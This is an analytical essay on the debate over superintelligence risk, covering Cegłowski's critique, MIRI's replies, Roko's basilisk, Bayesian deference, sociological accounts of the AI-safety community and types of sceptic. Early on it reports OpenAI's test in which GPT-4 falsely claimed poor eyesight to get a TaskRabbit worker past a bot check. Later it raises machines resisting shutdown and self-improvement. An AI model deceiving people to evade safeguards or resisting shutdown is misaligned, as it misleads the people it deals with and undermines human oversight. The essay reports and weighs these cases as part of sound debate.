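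Several of Cegłowski's other complaints were about the effects of the belief, which could be bad even if the belief were true. He thought it led rich programmers to see themselves as Batman and to ignore the poverty around them in California. He also thought that people who expected a machine to take over the world used this as a reason to take it over first. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman now runs OpenAI, which he and others founded in 2015 partly because they feared what somebody else might build, so the warning looks sound in hindsight.

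### Cegłowski's arguments about machines

Cegłowski kept all this apart from eleven inside arguments, which came first. In January 2017 MIRI answered both sets in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. Some of the inside arguments were jokes with a serious point. Cegłowski said that Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat but could not make it get into a carrier, so a machine without a body might have similar trouble with people. MIRI replied that people are much easier to persuade than cats, and that a program with an internet connection could hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

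In 2023 OpenAI described a test in which its model GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. This supports MIRI's narrower point that a program can get people to act for it without having a body, though the testers had helped GPT-4 and the episode was far from a machine taking over.

Cegłowski also doubted that a machine could repeatedly improve itself. He argued that brains are too interconnected for a surgeon to become more skilled by operating on his own, and he thought artificial minds might be just as interconnected. The successful AI of 2016 consisted of fairly simple neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, with no obvious part to adjust. MIRI answered that an AI might find a faster way to do the arithmetic in neural networks and install it in itself.

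In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do some of the multiplication used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. This was a case of an AI improving the process that produces it, but the gain was small and engineers decided whether to use it.

The two sides almost agreed about programming ethics into machines. Cegłowski said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no chance of programming ethics correctly at the first attempt. MIRI called this a good reason not to try, and wanted machines with limited tasks that would tolerate their makers' mistakes. Cegłowski's pessimism helps the worried side, because it gives no reason to think that a powerful machine built by careless people would be harmless.

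### The cult comparison and Roko's basilisk

Critics who compared the rationalists to a cult could point to the community's private vocabulary, its shared houses in Berkeley, its founder's large body of essays, and its belief that machines might soon bring either paradise or extinction. Yudkowsky himself had argued in a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", that any group with a common purpose drifts towards becoming a cult unless its members resist. In 2025 Anna Salamon, who by then ran the Center for Applied Rationality, told The New York Times that expecting AI to bring either utopia or death was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

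But unlike the visitors in robes, the rationalists argued with one another in public. Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's main forecast for years and remained a respected member. Friedenbach explained his reasons for leaving in a post on LessWrong itself. In the site's surveys, most readers did not name AI as the most likely catastrophe.

Journalists' favourite example of cultishness was Roko's basilisk. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help build it. He drew on an idea from decision theory, the study of rational choice, that a future agent can influence people who can predict what it will do. On this reasoning, anyone who read the post became a possible victim, so people named the argument after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the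 post and banned the subject for five years.

In July 2014 the online magazine Slate published David Auerbach's article about the episode, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". A later blog post by a critic, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, repeats Auerbach's report that Roko's idea had given several users nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". Many people concluded that rationalists generally believed in the basilisk and lived in fear of it.

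According to LessWrong's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, the users who commented on Roko's post broadly rejected his argument, pointing out that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same point in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), and added elsewhere that Roko had meant the scenario as an argument against building such an AI. Both accounts come from the community, so neither is neutral. But a blogger unsympathetic to the rationalists wrote in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) that the idea had become a meme for mocking them and that it was unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

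Yudkowsky had not accepted Roko's argument either. He deleted the post because it reported that someone was having nightmares and because he feared that a better version of the argument might work. The ban made matters worse because LessWrong's users could not explain there for five years that they disagreed with Roko, which left other people to tell the story.

A few people did believe such ideas. In 2025 The New York Times quoted the blog of Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a small breakaway group that the authorities have linked to several killings. LaSota had come to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she went on trying to save the world. The basilisk is therefore some evidence about how a community that prizes following strange arguments can affect its most vulnerable members, and about Yudkowsky's judgement as a moderator, but it has no bearing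 on whether a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals.

### When an argument makes its source irrelevant

In reply to the outside argument, MIRI asked how much anyone can learn about the world by studying human psychology. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. The same reasoning would have led people to dismiss the agronomist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that his crops would save a billion lives, since hardly anyone in history could truthfully say such a thing.

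MIRI argued that a useful objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. If a clown says that two and two make five, one can show that this implies zero equals one. That objection fails against a clown who says that two and two make four. Pointing out that the speaker is a clown works equally well in both cases, so it can't help anyone tell which claim is true.

This is correct when the listener can check the argument. But MIRI's historical examples were all people who turned out to be right, and every would-be aviator who failed could have offered the same defence. Someone who knew nothing about aeronautics and bet against every would-be aviator would have lost to the Wrights but won nearly all his other bets.

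MIRI accepted that an idea's strangeness is some evidence against it. But it argued that once listeners have heard good reasons for the idea, they need to give little weight to whether the speaker looks like a crank, because "argument screens off evidence from authority". The phrase comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* and has an exact meaning in probability theory.

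Yudkowsky gives the example of a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change his answer, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler.

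He thought experts and arguments are related in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see these arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. Someone who has fully assessed the arguments himself has no more use for the sign, which Yudkowsky wrote as

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

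Once we know the argument, learning the expert's opinion does not change the probability that the claim is true. For example, whether a proof is correct does not depend on who wrote it.

The equation holds only if the reader knows how good the argument is, and in practice he knows only how good it seems to him. A buyer who can test a gold ring in a laboratory can ignore who is selling it, but one who can only look at the ring should prefer a jeweller to a man in a car park, even if their rings look identical. The case for fearing superintelligence rests on claims about machines that nobody had built, so no reader in 2017 could test those claims.

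In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky assumed a reader able to follow the technical details. He wrote that nobody can stop relying on authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to have heard of the evidence on the other side, and because judging a step in the reasoning may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He said he would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading theorist of the subject, than to the same statement from himself. MIRI's reply left out most of these qualifications, which are the part of his argument that matters most to an outsider.

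MIRI also claimed that the worried side did well even on appearances, and listed ten researchers, including Russell, Horvitz, Selman and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. This was also an outside argument, and a fair reply to somebody who had compared believers to people in robes.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

Cegłowski took part of his case from a rationalist. In January 2013 Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters. Alexander found him obviously right, then read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another. They could not all be right, so Alexander decided that his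 feeling of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and he has since accepted what the professors say.

Alexander defended "epistemic learned helplessness" as correct Bayesian reasoning. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to mean giving up after repeated failure, and "epistemic" means concerning knowledge. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

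Most readers are better than that at telling good arguments from bad ones, but far from perfect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, and 30% of clever unsound ones. She meets an alarming argument from a source whose arguments she expects to be sound 2% of the time, and she finds it convincing. Out of 1,000 such arguments, 20 would be sound, and she would find 18 of them convincing. She would also find 294 of the 980 unsound ones convincing. Only 18 of the 312 convincing arguments would be sound, so she should think this one is about 6% likely to be sound.

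If she had expected 20% of the source's arguments to be sound, the same calculation would give 43%. She would then probably need to spend the afternoon hearing the visitors out, whereas before she could reasonably have sent them away, even though the argument is the same and she finds it equally persuasive. The table shows how the result depends on her skill as a judge.

| Sound arguments that convince her | Unsound arguments that convince her | Starting from 2% | Starting from 20% |
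|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 6% | 43% |
| 99% | 1% | 67% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Alexander, reading his books on ancient history, is in the top row, where arguments make no difference. Yudkowsky's equation describes the bottom row, where the source of an argument makes no difference because the starting figure no longer affects the answer. Outsiders who met the argument about superintelligence were somewhere in between, so the quarrel between Cegłowski and MIRI is largely over the starting figure. Cegłowski thought it should be very low for a movement of this kind, and MIRI disagreed.

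The reader can also look for the best rebuttals. Suppose her belief survives them 80% of the time if the argument is sound and 10% if it is not. If it survives, her 6% rises to 33%, and the 43% rises to 86%. This works only if competent people have written rebuttals. Alexander made the same point when a commenter said that it eventually becomes clear who is right in the debate over evolution. He replied that biologists answer creationists point by point, but historians rarely bother with pseudohistorians. AI researchers had published few detailed replies to MIRI by then, which puzzled Karnofsky.

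Another commenter, celandine13, denied that people were helpless to judge such claims. She had once been confused about strong AI, so she read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who did AI research, and ended up fairly sure of her opinion. She thought most educated people could do the same with a strange claim, and could at least notice when it depended on five separate assumptions. Someone replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident that global warming was a hoax.

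Cegłowski took from Alexander the advice to distrust persuasive strangers, but Alexander had applied it only to carefully built arguments in fields he knew little about. He still trusted his own reason on most subjects. He was also glad that some people never learn to distrust such arguments. He wrote that they are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Alexander became one of the best-known writers to argue that superintelligence is dangerous.

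### Deferring to common opinion

A reader who doubts her own judgement has to rely on someone else's. In *Common sense as a prior* (August 2013), Nick Beckstead, who had defended acting on small probabilities, advised people to believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. As a rough guide to who counts as trustworthy, he suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-standard education, which he mentioned he had not had himself as an undergraduate.

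Beckstead's rule allows a person to disagree with the group if its members would change their minds if they saw her evidence, and she can test this by trying to persuade them. He stressed that persuading people is different from beating them in an argument. The world's cleverest creationist could easily beat an ordinary schoolboy in a debate about evolution, but the boy should hardly change his mind, because he knows that other people could easily beat him by arguing the opposite side.

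He applied the rule to his own friends. He thought it "overwhelmingly likely" that LessWrong and effective altruism had blind spots, and that the people most attracted to them shared those blind spots. He wrote that trustworthy outsiders would take these communities more seriously if they knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in the communities' stranger opinions.

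In the comments, Wei Dai raised the case of BD+, a system to stop people copying Blu-ray discs. Several film studios gave BD+ as their reason for choosing Blu-ray over a rival format, and one analyst said it would take ten years to crack. Somebody cracked it about a month after the first discs that used it went on sale. Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless, but that nobody had a reason to tell the studios. Beckstead accepted that his rule could give the wrong answer in this case, but doubted that the executives could have done much better.

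Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that someone has to decide who is trustworthy. For a question about codes, he would ask the well-known cryptographer Bruce Schneier, not a crowd of Ivy League graduates. He thought AI experts had very little motivation to think well about Friendly AI, so he gave their opinion of it little weight. He wanted Beckstead to admit that the rule amounted to taking one's best guess about whom to trust. Beckstead answered that people should pick their signs of trustworthiness in advance and stick to them. This is a good answer, because anyone who chooses the experts afterwards can always find some who agree with him, and Yudkowsky's reason for discounting AI researchers was very convenient for MIRI.

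Yudkowsky expanded his case in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book of 2017. He described as "modest epistemology" the view that people should mistrust their own reasoning because others who reasoned wrongly felt just as sure. He objected that this proves too much. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually think they are awake. If people may not use the details of their own experience to distinguish themselves from dreamers, they should all believe there is a 33% chance that they are asleep now. Likewise, the first real superintelligence would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since everyone who had previously claimed such an intellect was mistaken.

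These examples refute a rule that forbids people to use specific evidence about themselves. But Beckstead's rule allows such evidence if other sensible people would accept it, and they would readily accept evidence that someone is awake. So the disagreement is about whether Yudkowsky had good evidence that his judgement was better than other people's.

His main example in the book was the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from reading economists' blogs that its policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars, and he wrote that real output had been falling and then grew by 2.3% after a new governor changed the policy. But Japan's economy had also grown in 2010 and 2012, before the change, and it barely grew in 2014. Many economists shared his opinion of the policy, so he may well have been right, but the growth figures don't show it.

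One reader suggested that Eliezer Yudkowsky prove his method by entering a public forecasting tournament, where the combined forecast of many people usually beats almost every individual. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor agreed with Yudkowsky, in a 2017 review titled *Inadequate Equilibria*, that people misuse the outside view to avoid thinking about theory, but thought he went "a bit overboard" in attacking it.

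### Which reference class?

The outside view works very well for some questions. In 2002 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first described their plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Shoppers would have predicted better by ignoring their plans and going by when they had finished the year before.

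Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and people disagree about which one fits superintelligence. Cegłowski compared believers to a UFO cult. That puts them with groups such as the followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Such groups have always been wrong so far. Those worried about superintelligence prefer a comparison with physicists such as Leó Szilárd, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford was calling hopes of atomic power moonshine. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a different comparison.

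A class made up only of early warnings that proved right is no use for forecasting, because nobody can tell whether a new warning belongs to it until the outcome is known. The class has to include warnings that educated people made with explicit arguments, whether or not they came true. It then includes the 1968 warning by Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They did not, partly because of Borlaug's wheat. It also includes the concern Cegłowski opened his talk with, that the first test of an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos considered this before the test and calculated that there was a comfortable margin of safety.

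The long record of failed predictions by doomsday sects is less informative about the risk of human extinction than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. The record still counts against people who predict smaller disasters or give exact dates.

Nobody has carefully counted how many educated warnings came true. If one in five did, the reader in the worked example should start at 20%. If she thinks the rationalists are more like Miller's followers, she should start at 2% or lower. The rationalists' published arguments and open disagreements make them more like Szilárd and Ehrlich. Even so, 20% would be a generous starting figure for a claim as extreme as the end of humanity.

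An individual's record is a more precise guide than either class. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI policy, examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that it had been unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident of a sudden takeoff, because the people who expected one had not yet dealt with many possible objections. When other researchers later published arguments for a slower takeoff, a number of people moved towards that view. After reading the comments, Garfinkel said he would soften or drop another of his criticisms. His is still an outside argument, but how one person has reasoned on this subject is much better evidence than whether people wear robes.

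Anyone who judges an argument by its supporters also has to revise that judgment when the supporters change. In 2011 Karnofsky could find almost no eminent supporters of MIRI's position. In 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the public statement on extinction from AI, and in 2024 Hinton won a Nobel Prize. The premises were nearly the same. An outsider who had rejected them because of who held them should have become more worried, unless he had some other reason not to.

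### The outside argument in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares make an inside argument. Companies train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, which rewards good behaviour but does not let anyone choose what the system will want. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it was a sign of nourishing food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with no nourishment. They expect a superintelligence to drift at least as far from its makers' intentions, and they want governments to ban further progress by treaty. The publisher advertised the book with praise from the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Neither is an expert on AI, so their praise was a rather weak outside argument.

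Some reviewers answered in the same way. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared reading the book to being locked in a room with the most annoying students you knew at college while they try magic mushrooms. This may be a fair description of the prose, but it gives no information about whether training can produce the wrong goals.

Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to the rationalists, made a more useful criticism. She complained that the authors' case still depended on a sudden jump in ability, an assumption they had hardly defended. Her objection would be worth answering whoever had made it, but Cegłowski's test might have ruled her out as too close to the believers.

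Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, reviewed the book for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but had no scientific case, and that their warnings helped AI companies by making the companies' products seem powerful. That April he had published *More Everything Forever*, a book about the futures Silicon Valley's billionaires want, including superintelligence, immortality and cities on Mars. He calls their outlook an "ideology of technological salvation" and argues that it lets them present growing their companies as a moral duty. His argument is close to the one in Cegłowski's talk.

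Becker also challenges the argument itself. He points out that exponential trends always end, and that intelligence may not be a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. These points deserve more weight in judging the danger than his account of the billionaires' motives, since a billionaire can hope to profit from a machine that is also dangerous. That account is more relevant to whether the billionaires should be trusted to build it.

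In August 2025 Asterisk published "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" by Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community. It described a handful of small groups that had gone badly wrong, including LaSota's. In Brennan's account, the Sequences attract people who hope that better thinking will solve all their problems and let them help decide humanity's future. Some of these people joined a leader who offered that, cut themselves off from other friends, and spent many hours examining one another's minds. Brennan thought the belief that the world was at stake made it easier to excuse almost anything. Brennan called these groups cults, but not the wider community, and did not treat them as evidence that the fear of superintelligence is mistaken.

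## How do social scientists explain the belief and the scepticism?

People in a dispute often give reasons for their own opinion but look for what caused their opponents to hold theirs. Commenters on Hanson's blog had arguments for expecting a singularity, but attributed Aaronson's doubts to his emotions. Cegłowski had eleven arguments for his own doubts, but described his opponents' belief as a substitute for religion. Sociologists of science have a rule against explaining beliefs this unevenly.

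### Symmetry and boundary work

David Bloor, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, argued in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery* for a symmetry principle, under which sociologists explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Suppose one Victorian doctor accepts that germs cause disease and another does not. A historian who explains the first man's belief by what he saw through a microscope and the second man's doubt by his vanity assumes that careful observers never go wrong and vain people are never right. Bloor would have the historian ask the same questions about both men, such as what they saw, who taught them and what they stood to lose. One of them could still be right about germs, but Bloor thought sociologists should leave that question out of their explanations. He also thought they should be willing to explain their own beliefs in the same way.

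Karnofsky is a useful case because he was a sceptic in 2012 and a believer by 2015. His friends may have influenced him in 2015, but his friends in 2012 may have done so too, since some of them found the idea of tool AI natural. Anyone who cites his friends only to explain the opinion they dislike breaks Bloor's rule.

The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for scientists' efforts to separate science from other activities, usually to win authority, money or independence. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer. Tyndall praised science as practical and based on experiment when he was competing with clergymen, but as a search for truth, whether or not it was useful, when he was competing with engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and he used whichever one excluded his rivals.

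Both sides did what sociologists call boundary work, which means trying to define what belongs to a field and who counts as an expert in it. The chairs of the Asilomar panel put the worry about superintelligence outside computer science by tracing it to novelists and futurists. Yudkowsky treated Friendly AI as a separate subject, in which most AI researchers were not experts. The 2015 open letter listed superintelligence alongside driverless cars and software verification, so a computer scientist could regard it as one more topic in the field. These moves affected who got a hearing, but they are not evidence for or against the argument that superintelligence is a risk.

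People still dispute what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss the simple view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On this view, someone who checks hiring software for racial bias works on AI safety. But they find that people in the field often talk as if AI safety were only about future catastrophes.

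### How the community sustains its beliefs

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, and four colleagues at Princeton began to examine how people concerned about AI produce and spread their ideas. They published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that they started with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded AI safety work until his business collapsed that November. She also interviewed people in the field. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the team had a second project, in which they asked people who work on alignment what they did every day and how they would know whether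 they were succeeding.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk, longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) and other overlapping groups have merged into one community. Four activities hold the community together: forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues show how these activities connect by describing an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the same forums.

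Careers advice plays a large part in this. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, recommends working on problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and has advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed pointed out in the podcast that AI safety is no longer neglected. Philanthropists have given it hundreds of millions of dollars, and the National Science Foundation has made grants from a pool of about $20 million. This weakens one of the rationalists' original arguments for prioritising it, though the danger could be as great as ever.

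Ahmed also described people posting research on forums without peer review and quickly building on one another's work, because they think the problem is urgent. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside team's test of its main claim, although nine discussed the limits of their results. The sample is tiny and Navaie assessed the papers alone, but even the upper end of the margin of error for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%.

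Prizes can reinforce a belief or correct it. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates, in either direction, of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Offering money for objections shows that the fund wanted more than agreement, but it chose the questions and would have judged whether an answer had changed its mind.

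Most of Ahmed's interviewees struck her as very earnest, and many seemed to want a community where they could discuss AI without stigma. Some people she had met wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they were not really effective altruists and just liked the people. The wish to avoid stigma also fits the early 2010s, when an academic could lose respect by taking the subject seriously.

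The study by Ahmed and colleagues is better at explaining how a belief spreads once it is funded than how it began. In 2011 MIRI worked out of four apartments, and very few people could have made a career of working on superintelligence risk. Most of the institutions the study describes exist because some people were already worried about that risk.

The study also lacks a comparison, because it deliberately did not examine other communities in depth. Physicists have conferences, grants and prizes too, so these do not show that a field's subject is a social invention. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compares AI safety with AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination. It analyses who wrote papers with whom, using 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborations with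 other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2% with one another. By this measure, safety researchers were only slightly more inward-looking than ethics researchers, who are their most frequent critics. The split is also less complete than these figures suggest, since 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects. But the analysis leaves out forum posts and unreviewed papers, where safety researchers may keep more to themselves.

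Ahmed is not a neutral observer. In the podcast she called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and complained that speculative fears were distracting policymakers from more ordinary harms. But she agreed with a friend who thought that things might "get really weird really soon", and she did not want to discard everything the community was doing. She suggested a fair test for people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years, which was to see what they said when the time was up. She was speaking in 2024, so the earliest deadline is 2027.

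She also recommended the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a public side of effective altruism from its core. Gleiberman argues that palatable causes such as animal welfare attract people to a movement whose leaders care more about AI and the far future. Some newcomers may well have joined this way. But Karnofsky started with global poverty and changed his priorities over several years, explaining his reasons in public, so at least one leader did not start with a hidden focus on AI and the far future.

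### The TESCREAL thesis

Ahmed and colleagues published their study in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024), the issue's editors argued in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their publications. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres contributed a much more hostile account of the movement. Gebru had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and Torres is a former longtermist.

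Gebru and Torres argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They trace it through seven overlapping ideologies, abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The Extropians, a mainly Californian group, took up this goal in the late 1980s and 1990s. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. According to *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a discussion between Gebru and Torres, they coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the site.

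Some of these connections are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2023 he apologised for a racist e-mail he had sent in the 1990s to the Extropians' mailing list, on which Yudkowsky also wrote. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed selecting embryos for intelligence, which Ahmed counted as a eugenicist thought experiment.

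DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the thesis on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how general AI became a dominant goal. In the paper, Gebru and Torres go further and claim that racism and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build it. They would need evidence about the people in the movement now to establish this, and the connections show only where some of its ideas came from. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination.

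In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) looked for effects of this history in current research. Working with Serena Oduro, Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none was mainly about it. Silva attributes this neglect to the movement's intellectual roots.

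But Silva and Oduro put each paper into only one category, and their definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper about racial bias would usually count as ethics even if its author also worried about extinction. The figures show that two groups of researchers divide the subject between them. They give little evidence about why, and don't establish that the division comes from eugenics.

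In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan responds to the thesis by asking whether the label tells us anything about the people it covers. In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that it treats quarrelling groups as something like a conspiracy and overlooks left-wing transhumanists. The label does cover people who strongly disagreed about AI. For example, Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, the same year he attacked MIRI's "Scary Idea".

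Gebru and Torres link the hope of paradise to the fear of apocalypse, since a technology powerful enough to bring one could bring the other. This may explain why these people thought about superintelligence when hardly anyone else did, but it can't explain why only some of them were frightened. The fear also existed outside these movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that more capable machines might come to dominate people.

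Most of the TESCREAL thesis is about origins, and the claims about prejudice and neglect are about how the people involved behave now. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because engineers normally test a system against a defined purpose. If this is true, it is a reason not to build one, regardless of where its builders' ideas came from. Yudkowsky has similar doubts about testing, and he too wants companies to stop trying to build such machines.

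The origins of a belief are relevant to its truth in a limited way, because they affect how much the number of believers counts as evidence. Ahmed's account of forums and funding is thus a good reason not to count a hundred people from the same student groups as a hundred independent witnesses. But we can't learn from it whether a capable machine would resist being switched off.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written after Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in 2025, the computer scientist and popular author Cal Newport suggests that rationalists had spent years asking what would happen if someone built a dangerous AI. After ChatGPT arrived, he suggests, they began asking what would happen when someone did. This doesn't fit the dates very well, because in 2011 the median respondent to LessWrong's survey already expected the singularity by 2080, and Yudkowsky already thought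 disaster was likely unless someone prevented it.

Newport also makes an inside argument, that nobody knows how to make current AI capable of building much better AI. This would be a good objection to a forecast of superintelligence within a few years, even if his history were wrong. He supported it by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. That claim was out of date by October 2026, when people were leaving such models to write and run software for hours.

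### Explaining the sceptics

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) divides sceptics into six types. Some know little about AI, and others are AI researchers who are not experts on safety. Some belong to sceptics' organisations and are used to doubting things. Some have not read the literature, and others know only weak versions of the argument. The last type has a bias or a conflict of interest, such as a salary from a company that builds AI.

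Yampolskiy's types of sceptic don't include people who studied the argument carefully and found a mistake in it. Hanson debated it with Yudkowsky for years, and Goertzel rejected it while he held a title at MIRI. Yampolskiy could call Goertzel the wrong kind of expert, just as he says that an expert on cement need not know where to put emergency exits. He is right that skill at building a system is different from skill at foreseeing its dangers. But people usually become experts on AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous. If only they may judge the argument, they will nearly always accept it.

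Yampolskiy says he aims to reduce scepticism, at least among AI researchers, and compares it to denial of climate change. His evidence for a consensus includes open letters, but the 2015 letter did not commit its signatories to any claim about the danger of superintelligence. He concedes that the evidence about superintelligent machines is weaker than the evidence about existing AI, because nobody can test a machine that does not exist. He therefore calls doubts about the dangers of future machines "skepticism" and uses "denial" mostly for doubts about existing ones. His concession about the evidence greatly weakens the comparison with climate change, because climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records.

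Some of Yampolskiy's types describe real people, such as the unworried experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* who knew little about AI safety. But believers can also be poorly read, or have a salary that depends on their opinion. Yampolskiy admits that films have made people on both sides too confident in their own expertise, but he assumes that the sceptics are mistaken and looks for most other causes of error only among them.

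In his 2018 paper "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool", Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence had been honest so far, but warned that companies might use it politically in future. Tobacco companies had delayed regulation for years by persuading people that scientists were still unsure whether cigarettes were harmful. Baum expected this method to work well for AI, because the subject really is uncertain and companies could easily find sceptics to quote.

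The sceptics could still be right, because a company can also profit from spreading a true claim. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Baum suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. They may find it hard to feel useful if computers are about to surpass them. That could be true of some sceptics, but the same kind of explanation works for believers. Ahmed thought people in AI safety had created a flattering story in which they were heroes.

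Baum's prediction has partly come true. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support American candidates who opposed strict regulation of AI. But the fund's organisers talked mainly about jobs, innovation and competition with China, and did not need to convince voters that superintelligence was impossible.

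### What happened when the two sides talked

If sceptics doubt the risk only because they don't know the argument, they should become more worried after discussing it at length with people who do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested this in 2023 and published the results a year later as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were generalists with good forecasting records, mostly "superforecasters" (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments). The other two were specialists.

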